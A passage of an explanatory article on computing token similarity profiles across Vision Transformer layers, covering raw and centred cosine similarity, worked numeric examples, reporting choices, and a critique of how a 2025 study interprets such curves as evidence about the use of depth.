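# Token similarity across the layers of Vision Transformers: how to measure it and what it says about the use of depth

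## What a token similarity profile is and why it is used to study depth

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that treats an image as a set of small square patches. It represents each patch by a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers with the same internal design. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the architecture by applying the transformer, originally developed for language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Common ViTs have between 12 and 40 layers. Each layer adds computation, so what the layers contribute is of practical as well as scientific interest.

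A token similarity profile is a curve showing how closely an image's patch vectors resemble one another at each layer. Researchers compute it for many images and plot the average against depth. The curve is quick to make, and its falls, flat stretches and rises look like stages of processing, but it is much harder to establish that they are.

### From an image to a stack of tokens

A ViT with patches 16 pixels wide divides a 224 × 224 colour image into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. (In general, an image of height H and width W yields N = HW/P² patches of side P.) Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to produce the patch token, the vector that represents that patch. A patch token has 384 numbers in a small ViT, 768 in a base model and 1,024 in a large one. The token stays the same size as its values change from layer to layer,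 so layers can be compared directly.

Before the first layer, the model puts an extra learned vector, the [CLS] token, in front of the patch tokens. This token does not correspond to any patch, and many models compute their classification from it. The model also adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that encodes where the patch lies. Without it, the attention step described next would treat the patches as an unordered set.

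The 197 tokens then enter the first block, as this kind of layer is usually called. A block has two parts. Attention builds an update for each token out of a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights depend on what the tokens contain. A small feed-forward network then works on each token separately, with no exchange between patches. Both parts add their result to the token instead of replacing it:

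x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

(The model also rescales the tokens before each step, which these lines leave out.) Because of this addition, called a skip or residual connection, a token keeps what earlier blocks added to it. A block can leave its input almost unchanged by adding very little to it, and the network still runs if an experimenter deletes a block.

A base model has 12 blocks, numbered 0 to 11, and a large model has 24, numbered 0 to 23. In the original design, the classifier uses only the [CLS] token from the last block, so the patch tokens from that block don't affect the prediction.

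### Norm, cosine and linear probe

The norm of a vector is its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their norms, so it lies between −1 and 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have cosine similarity 1, although the second is twice as long. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0, because they are perpendicular.

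Raw similarity is the average cosine over all pairs of different patch tokens of one image at one layer. Centred similarity is the same average after subtracting the image mean (the average of that image's patch tokens) from each token. A profile can use either measure, and the two resulting profiles can look very different.

A linear probe instead measures what a simple classifier can read from a layer. The experimenter freezes the model, collects its activations at that layer and trains a linear classifier on them with labelled images. Suppose a layer produces two numbers per image, with cats at (2, 1) and (3, 1) and dogs at (1, 2) and (1, 3). The rule "cat if the first number is larger" classifies all four correctly. If the cats were at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the dogs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line would separate them, and the best linear probe would get three of the four right.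 The layer would still contain everything needed to tell cats from dogs. Probe accuracy therefore measures how accessible the information is to a linear classifier, and low accuracy does not mean the information is absent.

### Similar tokens and similar layers

People use "similarity across layers" for two different measurements. The profile plots the first, which compares different tokens at the same layer. The second compares one layer's representation with another's, for instance by taking the cosine between a patch token as it enters a block and the same token as it leaves.

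A flat stretch of the profile is no evidence that the blocks are idle, as an invented example shows. An image has two patches whose tokens at some layer are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the next block swaps their values. The cosine between the two tokens is 0 both before and after the block, so the profile is flat, just as it would be if the block had added nothing. Yet each token has turned through a right angle, so the similarity between the layers is also 0. A change in raw similarity does prove that the block turned some tokens, because raw similarity depends only on the tokens' directions.

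Most of the earlier literature compares layers with each other. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which records how similar a layer's representations of different inputs are in a table, then compares the tables of two layers. They found early and late layers far more alike in ViTs than in ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. When they trained ViTs without skip connections in one block, the layers before that block had little in common with the layers after it. Some of the similarity between layers therefore comes from the additive design of skip connections, and we should expect it even where every block does something useful.

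Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) showed in *Tracing Representation Progression* that plain cosine similarity gives similar results to CKA in a transformer. They compared each image's [CLS] token across the layers of a small ViT. When they trained it on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, the later layers were all highly similar to one another, which they took as a sign that some of those layers were redundant. When they trained the same architecture on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, this did not happen, and similarity fell quickly even between neighbouring layers. The apparent redundancy therefore depended on the data as well as on the number of blocks.

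Comparing tokens within a layer is also useful. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) tracks the cosine similarity between patches, and between the [CLS] token and the patches, in DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained without labels on 142 million images. In its measurements, the feed-forward step raises the similarity between the [CLS] token and the patches, much as attention does, although it processes each token separately. It can do so by pushing all tokens in a common direction, so rising similarity doesn't necessarily mean that tokens are exchanging information.

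### The depth question

We want to know whether a given block does useful work, repeats an earlier block's work, or only mixes the tokens. These possibilities overlap, because mixing tokens and repeating an operation can both be useful. For example, mixing can help the model interpret a patch of fur by adding context from a patch that shows an ear.

The direct way to find out whether a model needs a block is to remove the block. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (Viespoli and Nanni, 2026) does this for several ViTs, removing the blocks whose output has the highest cosine similarity with their input. In ViT-Base, removing the block with the highest similarity lowered ImageNet accuracy by 7 points from 80.3%, and removing four blocks lowered it to 3.3%. By contrast, the 40-block DINOv2-Giant kept 98.4% of its accuracy after ten blocks were removed. A block that barely changes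 the direction of its tokens can therefore still matter a great deal, at least in a shallow model whose later blocks have had no chance to adapt to the removal.

In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) noticed that the layers of many ViTs fall into a few contiguous groups with similar representations. Similar representations do not guarantee similar computations, so they tested for repeated computation by training a substitute for a base-sized DINOv2 with only two distinct blocks, each applied several times in a row. The substitute recovered 96% of the original's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. It lost more on segmentation, where the model must label every pixel, scoring 39.6 against the original's 47.5 on the usual overlap measure. These results are evidence that the model reuses a few operations, but not that it could stop early, because the substitute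 runs for as many steps as the original.

Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, shortened the network by fusing groups of neighbouring layers into single trained replacements. On natural images, the result stayed competitive with the original at half the depth. This is compatible with the collapse of ViT-Base under plain deletion, because one block can do some of the work of a group if it is trained to.

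### Why a cheap curve appeals

Of these tests, probes and accuracy measurements need labels, and replacement blocks need training. Deletion needs no training, but there are 4,095 ways to remove one or more blocks from a 12-block model and more than 16 million for a 24-block model, so nobody tries them all. Studies of how training affects the use of depth take even more compute. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained ViTs from scratch, some at full depth throughout and others starting with four layers and inserting more during training. The finished networks had identical architectures but differed in probe accuracy at the middle layers and in how strongly skipping a layer disturbed the layers after it.

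A similarity curve needs only a trained model and some images. One runs the images through the model, stores the tokens after each block and computes cosine similarities. Viespoli and Nanni's scores for the similarity between a block's input and output took a few seconds per model to compute on one graphics processor, with 512 unlabelled images and no gradients. A profile of the similarity within layers has the same basic requirements and gives a value for every block, so one can compare models of different sizes.

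Intuitively, the curve may also reflect how a model uses depth. Attention is the only step that moves information between patches, and it does so by averaging, which makes tokens more alike. For example, the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding their average, (0.5, 0.5), to each gives (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. On this interpretation, patches keep their own content where the curve is low and converge on a shared representation of the image where it rises. The feed-forward finding in DINOv2 is one reason for caution, because adding a common direction to the tokens produces the same rise whether or not it comes from attention.

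### The November 2025 study

In November 2025, Anantha Padmanaban Krishna Kumar of Boston University published a study that bases an argument about depth on a similarity profile. It covers three pretrained models, all of which use 16-pixel patches and so have 196 patch tokens per image.

| Model | Blocks | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 12 | 384 |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 768 |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 | 1,024 |

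The small and base models have the same depth but different widths, and the large model is deeper and wider than either. The images come from the ImageNet validation set, which holds 50,000 photographs. The study measures raw and centred similarity at every layer. It also uses linear probes, decoders meant to reconstruct the input patches from later tokens, and an analysis of attention as a network of links between tokens.

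Krishna Kumar's central claim is that centred similarity drops early (Cliff), stays low and flat through the middle (Plateau) and rises late (Climb). Krishna Kumar also argues that good models pass through these phases cleanly, and that ViT-L uses about ten additional blocks to spread information, with little benefit.

That second part is a claim about waste, and the evidence for it is correlational, as the study acknowledges, because Krishna Kumar measured frozen models and did not intervene in any of them. The criticism of ViT-L is based on how the classes are arranged at the last layer and how many blocks the model takes to get there, not on its final probe accuracy, which is the highest of the three at 85.52%, against 84.20% for ViT-B and 78.82% for ViT-S. A month later, in *Parameter Reduction Improves Vision Transformers*, Krishna Kumar (2025) did intervene, training a ViT-B/16 in which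 adjacent blocks share their feed-forward weights. The model reached 81.47% on ImageNet with 32.7% fewer parameters and the same amount of computation, which again supports repeating weights but not removing steps of computation.

"ViT-B/16" specifies only an architecture, so it matters which trained weights, or checkpoints, lie behind the three names. The ViT-Base that Viespoli and Nanni pruned was trained first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of about 14 million images, and then on ImageNet, and it scores 80.3%. Another public ViT-B/16 was trained on the same two datasets with a different recipe and scores 84.22%, according to Arm's *vit base timm int8 litert*, the page for a compressed version. That is very close to the 84.20% of the 2025 study's last-layer probe, which makes this second checkpoint a plausible candidate for the one the study used. The match is only a hint, because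 a newly trained probe and a model's own classifier can give different accuracies, and the probe's 95% interval runs from 83.32% to 85.00%.

Training differences of this kind affect how a model depends on its blocks. DeiT-Base has the same architecture as ViT-Base but a different training recipe, and Viespoli and Nanni found that it withstands roughly twice as many block removals before it collapses. The amount of pretraining data can also change how model sizes rank. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet alone, their large models did worse than their base models. The two performed about equally with ImageNet-21k, and the full benefit of the larger models appeared only with 303 million images.

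## Computing the profile step by step

Computing a similarity profile takes little arithmetic, but most steps allow more than one choice, and some choices change the result by more than the differences between layers that people interpret.

### Recording the tokens

Run the images through the model with dropout and any other training-time randomness switched off. Store the tokens before the first block and after every block.

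Similarity before the first block can be measured either before or after the model adds the position embeddings. The November 2025 study *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* records both, labeling the bare patch tokens layer −2 and the tokens with position embeddings layer −1, so its curve for a 12-block model has 14 points. In ViT-B/16, raw similarity falls from 0.540 to 0.210 between these two points, and a curve that starts at block 0 omits this drop.

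It also matters whether one reads the tokens before or after layer normalisation, the rescaling that precedes attention and the feed-forward network in each block:

LN(x) = g · (x − m)/s + b

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the token's entries, and g and b are learned vectors that act entry by entry. Layer normalisation makes the tokens more equal in length, stretches some dimensions relative to others and adds the same offset b to every token. Subtracting the image mean cancels the offset but not the other two effects.

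In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026), Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues measured token similarity before and after the normalisation that precedes attention, using 1,000 images and several pretrained models. Similarity among patch tokens fell only slightly and stayed positive, while similarity between [CLS] and the patches dropped to about zero or below. These are averages over all blocks, so the effect on patches could be larger at particular layers.

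Marouani and colleagues read the patch tokens after the model's final layer normalisation for segmentation, but without it for depth estimation. A script that takes the last point of a profile from the model's output and the other points from the blocks can easily mix the two conventions. The mismatch then affects the last point of the curve, where it could look like a late rise or hide a real one.

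One can also compare attention keys instead of token vectors. *Similarity-Aware Token Pruning* (Jeddi, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) does this to find redundant tokens. A key is a learned projection of a token that attention uses to set its weights. Two tokens with identical keys receive the same weight from every other token even if their full vectors differ, so a key profile and a token profile may differ.

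### Dropping the tokens that belong to no patch

The next step is to remove the [CLS] token and any register tokens. Register tokens are extra learned vectors that some newer models use to store information about the whole image.

Including the [CLS] token changes raw similarity only a little. With 196 patches and one [CLS] token, about 1% of the pairs involve [CLS]. If the patches have an average similarity of 0.5 and [CLS] is perpendicular to all of them, the average falls by 0.005 (our calculation). Centred similarity is more sensitive, because a [CLS] token with a much larger norm than the patch tokens also pulls the image mean towards itself.

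### Subtracting a mean

For raw similarity, skip this step. For centred similarity, average the N patch tokens x₁, …, x_N of the image and subtract the result from each of them:

x̄ = (x₁ + … + x_N)/N

cᵢ = xᵢ − x̄

There is a good reason to choose this vector. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, prove that of all the single vectors one could subtract from every token, the image mean leaves the smallest total squared length. But there are other means to subtract, and they remove different things. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits each token at a given layer into four parts, which in the case of images are:

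token = dataset mean + position part + image part + remainder

The dataset mean is the average token over all images and positions. The position part is the difference between the average token at that position over all images and the dataset mean. The image part is the difference between the image mean and the dataset mean. The remainder is what these three don't account for.

| Mean subtracted | What stays in each token |
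|---|---|
| Dataset mean | Position part, image part, remainder |
| Mean per position | Image part, remainder |
| Image mean | Position part, remainder |

Subtracting the dataset mean leaves the image part, which all tokens of an image share and which usually keeps their similarity high. Subtracting the image mean removes that shared part but leaves the position part, so patches can still be similar because of where they lie. Subtracting the mean per position leaves the image part and, just after the model adds the position embeddings, removes them completely, since they are the same for every image. In later layers, it removes only their average effect.

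The dataset mean and the per-position means depend on the images used to compute them. The image mean uses only the image itself, so it is easier to reproduce.

### Normalising and averaging over pairs

Divide each vector by its norm to get a unit vector uᵢ. Cosine similarity is then just a dot product, and the average over all pairs of different tokens is:

S = (sum of uᵢ · uⱼ over all i ≠ j) / (N(N − 1))

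The sum and the denominator both count each pair twice, once in each order. Some papers count each pair once and divide by N(N − 1)/2, which gives the same number.

An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, but there is no need to form them. Let R be the length of the average unit vector:

R = ‖(u₁ + … + u_N)/N‖

Yusupov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025), in *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias*, use R itself, under the name resultant length, to measure how alike the tokens of a language model are. It is 1 if all tokens point the same way and 0 if their directions cancel out. To get from R to S, expand the squared length of the sum u₁ + … + u_N. It equals N²R². It also equals the sum of all dot products uᵢ · uⱼ, which consists of N products of a token with itself, each equal to 1, and the products of different tokens. The latter therefore add up to N²R² − N, and dividing by N(N − 1)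 gives:

S = (N R² − 1)/(N − 1)

Similarly, the average cosine between two separate sets of vectors is the dot product of their average unit vectors. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) uses this to compare a text with a whole training set while storing only one vector for the set.

Because R cannot be negative, the formula also implies that S cannot be less than −1/(N − 1), which is about −0.0051 for 196 tokens and −0.0017 for 576. A centred similarity slightly below zero is therefore close to the lowest possible value, and does not mean that the patches point in strongly opposed directions.

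Including self-pairs (the cosine of each token with itself, which is always 1) turns the average into R², which exceeds S by (1 − S)/N. With 196 tokens, the difference is about 0.003 when S is 0.5 and 0.005 when S is at the floor. This difference hardly matters for a raw profile, but it is at least as large as many centred values. Krishna Kumar reports negative centred similarities, which R² cannot produce, so we can infer that the study left self-pairs out.

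Leaving out each token's similarity with itself also makes it easier to compare raw similarity between images with different numbers of patches. *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (2026) considers N independent unit vectors whose expected value has length A. R² includes the self-similarities, and its average, A² + (1 − A²)/N, falls as N grows. Without them, the mean similarity is (N R² − 1)/(N − 1), which has the average A² for any N. The patches of an image are not independent, so this result applies only loosely to them, and it does not apply to centred tokens, which always sum to zero.

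Another variant uses the absolute value of each cosine. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification*, define patch similarity this way in their work on why deep ViTs train unstably, leaving out [CLS] and self-pairs:

P = (sum of |uᵢ · uⱼ| over all i ≠ j) / (N(N − 1))

This treats a vector and its exact opposite as perfectly alike. Yusupov and colleagues object to measures based on singular values for the same reason. If a model represented "good" by v and "bad" by −v, the two words would count as homogeneous under such a measure.

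Taking the absolute value of each cosine does not change raw similarity as long as all the cosines are positive. After centring, it changes the average a lot, because positive and negative cosines no longer cancel. Even vectors with random directions then have an average of about √(2/(πd)) instead of zero, where d is the number of dimensions. This is 0.041 for a small ViT, 0.029 for a base model and 0.025 for a large one (our calculation), so a comparison between model sizes would include a difference due only to the number of dimensions. The absolute value also rules out the shortcut through R, so one has to compute the cosine of every pair.

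### An example by hand

Suppose an image has four patches with the tokens (3, 1), (3, −1), (4, 0) and (2, 0).

The first two tokens have norm √10, and the others have norms 4 and 2. The unit vectors are (0.949, 0.316), (0.949, −0.316), (1, 0) and (1, 0). The first two tokens have cosine (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, the last two have cosine 1, and the other four pairs each have cosine 0.949. Raw similarity is the average over the six pairs, 5.595/6 ≈ 0.93. The shortcut gives the same value, since the average unit vector is (0.974, 0), R² is 0.949, and (4 × 0.949 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.93.

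The image mean is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which all have norm 1. Two pairs are opposites with cosine −1, and the other four are perpendicular, so the centred similarity is −2/6, or −1/3. This is the lowest possible value for four tokens. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that the pairwise cosines of N centred vectors of equal length always average −1/(N − 1), so these four tokens had to reach it.

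The table shows what happens to these two numbers when one changes a single step.

| Change | Raw similarity | Centred similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | −0.33 |
| Include self-pairs | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Use absolute cosines | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Normalise the tokens before subtracting their mean | – | −0.05 |
| Subtract a dataset mean of (1, 0) instead of the image mean | – | 0.86 |

The order of centring and normalising is easy to get wrong in code. If the tokens (4, 0) and (2, 0) lie on opposite sides of the image mean, centring first makes them point in opposite directions. Normalising first turns both into (1, 0), so their cosine is still 1 after subtracting the mean of the unit vectors.

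### From single images to a curve

S is computed separately for each image and layer, and averaged over images only at the end. *Seeing without Looking* (2026), which studies the vision encoders of vision-language models, uses the same order with up to 576 tokens per image.

Both tokens in a pair come from the same image, so the profile measures whether the patches of that image tend to point in the same direction. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, also allows pairs of vectors from different inputs. Its average therefore measures whether all vectors at a layer tend to point in the same direction.

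One can compute a 95% interval with the bootstrap by drawing as many images as the set contains, at random and with replacement, and averaging their values of S. After many repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The draw has to be over images rather than pairs of tokens, because the 19,110 pairs in an image share the same 196 tokens and are far from independent.

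The whole procedure looks like this for a model with L blocks:

```
function similarity(x, centred):      # x: N patch tokens, one per row
    if centred:
        x = x - mean of the rows of x
    u = each row of x divided by its norm
    R2 = squared norm of the mean of the rows of u
    return (N * R2 - 1) / (N - 1)

for each image i:
    x = patch tokens before position embeddings
    S[i, -2] = similarity(x, centred)
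    x = x + position embeddings
    S[i, -1] = similarity(x, centred)
    x = x with [CLS] and any register tokens added
    for b = 0 to L - 1:
        x = block[b](x)
        S[i, b] = similarity(patch tokens of x, centred)

profile = mean of S over images
repeat 2000 times:
    draw images with replacement
    store the mean of S over the drawn images, for every layer
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the stored means, per layer
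```

Each repetition uses the same drawn images for all layers, so the repetitions give an interval for the difference between two layers, which is needed to decide whether the curve rises between them. The same method works for comparing two models measured on the same images.

A completely uniform image has identical patch tokens before the position embeddings, so centring turns them all into zero vectors, which have no direction. It is best to leave such an image out at that layer and report the omission. Centred similarity near the floor needs more than three decimals. Krishna Kumar reports −0.004 for ViT-L/16 at each of blocks 0 to 8, so rounding has hidden any differences among those nine values.

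### What the intervals cover

The intervals in the 2025 study are very narrow. After the last block of ViT-B/16, raw similarity is 0.686, with a 95% interval from 0.685 to 0.687. (One interval looks wide, with an upper end of 0.22 for a centred similarity of 0.021 in ViT-L/16, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 0.022.)

Images can differ widely even when the interval is narrow, because the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images. If the figure for ViT-B/16 covers all 50,000 validation images, an interval of ±0.001 corresponds to a standard deviation between images of about 0.11 (our calculation, which is rough because the interval is rounded). Many single images would then lie below 0.6 or above 0.75. With only 1,000 images, the interval would still be about ±0.007, so a small dataset is enough for a rough raw profile.

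More importantly, the interval covers only the choice of images. Training a ViT starts from random weights and shows the model its training images in a random order, so training the same architecture twice with the same recipe produces two different sets of weights. If one trained a model at random from a given recipe and measured it on n images, the variance of the resulting average would be roughly:

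variance = V(run) + V(image)/n

V(image) is the variance between images for one model, and V(run) is the variance between training runs. Adding images reduces the contribution of V(image) but not that of V(run). A single checkpoint is not enough to estimate V(run), because the bootstrap resamples images while the weights stay fixed. Suppose three runs of the same recipe gave 0.62, 0.69 and 0.74, each with an interval of ±0.001. Each interval would be correct for its own model, but none would contain another model's value.

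The size of V(run) for real profiles is unknown because Krishna Kumar reports only one pretrained model per model size. Gong and colleagues trained a 12-block model three times with their method, with accuracies between 82.82% and 82.89%, but they did not report similarity for the separate runs. Stable accuracy is weak evidence for a stable profile, because in a model that classifies from [CLS] alone, training does not directly constrain the last block's patch tokens to take the same values in every run.

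The profile also depends on how much the model has been trained. Razzhigaev and colleagues measured the share of variance along the single strongest direction at each layer of two language models, Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, during training. That share grew and then levelled off, so two checkpoints from the same run can have different profiles.

A gap between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 many times wider than the intervals therefore shows that these two checkpoints differ on such images. Attributing the gap to the architectures would require training several models of each size and checking that the difference between sizes is larger than the variation between runs of the same size.

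### What a report has to state

Krishna Kumar describes raw and centred similarity in words and links to public code, but the paper gives no formula for them and does not name the checkpoints or say how it handled layer normalisation. To reproduce a curve without searching someone's code, a reader needs to know:

- the exact checkpoint, including its training data and recipe, and the training step if there are several;
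- the images, how many there are, how the authors resized and cropped them, and how many patches each one has;
- where each point on the curve comes from, including whether the first point precedes the position embeddings and whether any point, the last one in particular, follows a layer normalisation;
- whether the vectors are tokens or attention keys, and which extra tokens the authors dropped;
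- which mean they subtracted, over which images, and whether they did so before normalising;
- whether the cosines are signed or absolute, and whether the average includes self-pairs;
- whether all pairs come from within one image, and how the authors averaged over images;
- what the bootstrap resampled and how many times;
- how many separately trained models stand behind each curve;
- the values themselves, with at least four decimals for centred similarity.

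## What subtracting the mean removes and what can still move the number

People centre tokens because the vectors in a transformer often share a large component, which keeps raw cosines high even when the tokens otherwise differ. Suppose each token of an image is the sum of a long vector shared by all patches and a short vector of its own. The tokens then all point in nearly the same direction, even if the short vectors are perpendicular to one another. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare this to a distant galaxy, whose stars may be far apart but all lie in the same direction from Earth. Subtracting the shared vector moves the viewpoint to the middle of the galaxy, from which the stars appear in different directions.

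### The component that tokens share

A set of vectors is isotropic if it varies equally in all directions, and anisotropic otherwise. Many papers use "anisotropic" more loosely, for vectors with a high average cosine similarity. Krishna Kumar uses this looser sense to justify centring, arguing that the tokens of deep ViTs occupy a narrow cone and that the resulting high baseline similarity can hide smaller changes from layer to layer.

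*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) looked for such a component in language, speech and vision models. In most vision transformers, at least some layers had a clearly positive average cosine, but MiT had an average near zero and the plain ViT had a low average at every layer. The average cosine in vision transformers also tended to rise and fall across layers with the norm of the mean vector, as one would expect if a shared component caused it. Most convolutional networks showed no such relation.

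That last result seems to conflict with the raw similarity of 0.686 after the last block of Krishna Kumar's ViT-B/16. But Godey and colleagues drew their pairs at random from the whole validation set, so nearly every pair came from two different images, and their average does not capture the image part that the tokens of one image share. Both results can hold for the same model if the tokens of each image share a direction and this direction differs between images. (The two studies may have used different checkpoints, so this is only a possible explanation.)

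If so, most of what centring removes is information about the image. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, a 2026 reassessment of how these models store global information, builds one of its image features by concatenating the [CLS] token with the mean of the output patch tokens, so half of that feature is the vector that centring removes.

A component shared by all images may also be useful. Godey and colleagues added the same random vector to every input of an untrained transformer block. As they made the vector longer, attention became sharper, putting more weight on a few tokens. They also found that as a BERT language model trained and its attention sharpened, its average key and average query (the two projections that attention compares) grew more aligned or more opposed. They suggest that the shared component helps a model attend to specific tokens, but they present this as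 a correlation and had no intermediate checkpoints to test it in vision models.

### Raw similarity as the share of the mean

Raw similarity has a simple meaning if all tokens of an image have the same norm r. Each token is the image mean x̄ plus its centred version cᵢ. The centred tokens sum to zero, so the cross terms cancel when one averages the squared norms:

r² = ‖x̄‖² + average of ‖cᵢ‖²

If the token norms are all roughly equal to r, the unit vectors are approximately xᵢ/r, and their average has length R ≈ ‖x̄‖/r. R² is then approximately the share of the tokens' squared length that lies in the image mean. It is also the average cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself. Raw similarity leaves out these self-pairs, which lowers it by at most about 0.005 for 196 tokens. The raw profile therefore shows roughly how much of the tokens' squared length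 lies in their mean, which is the part that centring removes.

On this assumption, the image mean accounts for about 69% of the squared length after the last block of ViT-B/16 (our calculation). In ViT-L/16, it accounts for about a fifth or less from block 0 to block 16, where raw similarity stays below 0.21. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees between two tokens, which is too wide for a narrow cone, although Krishna Kumar describes the raw values as consistently high across most layers. A cosine of 0.2 is still far above chance, because the cosines of random vectors with 1,024 entries scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Most layers therefore have a real but modest shared component, and it is dominant only in the last few.

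### Why centring almost fixes the average

Centring removes more than a baseline. Since the centred tokens sum to zero, the squared length of their sum is also zero:

0 = ‖c₁ + … + c_N‖² = (sum of ‖cᵢ‖²) + (sum of cᵢ · cⱼ over all i ≠ j)

If every centred token has norm r, the first sum is Nr² and each product in the second is r² times a cosine. The N(N − 1) cosines therefore add up to −N, and their average is exactly −1/(N − 1).

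This proves the identity by Abrahao that the four-token example illustrated. The proof requires no assumption about how the tokens are arranged, so the average is the same whether they form tight groups, lie along a line or spread evenly over hundreds of dimensions.

Abrahao's lemma also covers unequal norms. The average dot product between two different centred tokens is always −1/(N − 1) times their average squared norm. Centred similarity can therefore rise above its floor only because cosine similarity divides each dot product by the two tokens' norms.

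Krishna Kumar reports values between −0.005 and −0.003 in many of the early layers of all three models, at or just above the floor of −0.0051. Almost any set of tokens with similar norms after centring would give such values, so they are not evidence that the patches carry diverse content.

Abrahao made this mistake in earlier work on language models. After centring, ten category means had an average cosine of about −0.10, close to the −0.111 of an arrangement in which all pairs form the same angle. Abrahao first took this as a sign that training had produced such an arrangement, but random categories of the same words scored as well or better, as the identity implies.

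Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) had warned of the problem five years earlier in *IsoScore*. They define isotropy by the covariance matrix, which describes how much the data vary in each direction and does not depend on the mean. They drew points from three two-dimensional Gaussian distributions centred at zero, whose variance along one axis was 1, 3 or 75 times that along the other. The first cloud is round and the third is almost a line, yet the average cosine is about zero for all three, so they all count as perfectly isotropic under a score based on it. The average cosine met only one of the six requirements they derived from their definition, which was that rotating the data should not change the score.

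The same reading still appears in current work. Brzozowski and Chung computed k-means centroids from the activations of DINOv2, and centring reduced the average cosine between them from 0.298 to −0.001. They describe this as consistent with centroids spread isotropically around the origin, but it is equally consistent with many other arrangements. Centring does remove the bias they were concerned about, and their main argument, about how researchers initialise a method for finding features, does not depend on this reading.

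The average cosine of zero-mean data can be far from 0 if the distribution is not symmetric. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) slightly overstate the effect of centering when they write that the average is 0 regardless of the distribution's shape. This is true of a zero-mean Gaussian, where each vector is as likely as its opposite, but the patches of an image need not have that symmetry.

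### Two groups of patches

Suppose an image has two kinds of patch, bird and sky. Every bird patch has the token a and every sky patch has the token b, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors.

If the bird covers half of the image, each group has 98 tokens. The image mean lies halfway between a and b, so after centring the two groups point in exactly opposite directions. There are 9,506 pairs within a group, with cosine 1, and 9,604 pairs across groups, with cosine −1. The average is

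(9,506 − 9,604)/19,110 = −0.005

which is the floor. The tokens could hardly be less diverse, since there are only two different vectors among 196, and yet centred similarity takes its lowest possible value.

Now let the bird cover a quarter of the image, with 49 tokens against 147. The image mean moves towards the sky, so the centred bird tokens become three times as long as the centred sky tokens. The two groups still point in opposite directions, but there are now 11,907 pairs within a group and only 7,203 across. The average becomes

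(11,907 − 7,203)/19,110 = 0.246

Only the size of the bird has changed. For a group that covers a fraction p of the image, the similarity after subtracting the mean is close to (1 − 2p)², so cropping the photograph differently would change it too. Raw similarity also rises, from 0.497 to 0.623, because two randomly chosen patches are now more likely to be of the same kind.

### A few long tokens

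In the next example, centring creates similarity that was not there before. There are 192 tokens that are unit vectors, all perpendicular to one another, and four tokens of length 20 that share a single direction perpendicular to the rest. The six pairs of long tokens have a cosine of 1 and all other pairs have a cosine of 0, so raw similarity is 6/19,110, or about 0.0003.

The four long tokens make up 2% of the image but dominate its mean, which has a component of 4 × 20/196 ≈ 0.41 in their direction. Subtracting it gives each of the 192 short tokens the same component of −0.41 along a direction in which it previously had none. This has the following effect on the cosines:

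| Pair | Number of pairs | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short tokens | 18,336 | 0 | 0.139 |
| One short, one long | 768 | 0 | −0.379 |
| Two long tokens | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The average similarity after centring is 0.118. Dropping the four long tokens before computing the mean brings it back down to the floor, which is −0.005 for the remaining 192 tokens.

The effect grows quickly with the length of the four tokens, while raw similarity stays at 0.0003 throughout (our calculations):

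| Length of the four tokens | Centred similarity |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.005 |
| 5 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.118 |
| 40 | 0.357 |

Centred similarity also depends on the directions of the long tokens. If the four tokens of length 20 point in four perpendicular directions, their contributions to the mean are spread across those directions, and centred similarity is 0.030. If two of them point one way and two the opposite way, their contributions cancel and centred similarity is again −0.005, even though the norms are just as unequal. The example is relevant in practice because real vision transformers contain tokens much longer than the rest.

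### What lifts the average off the floor

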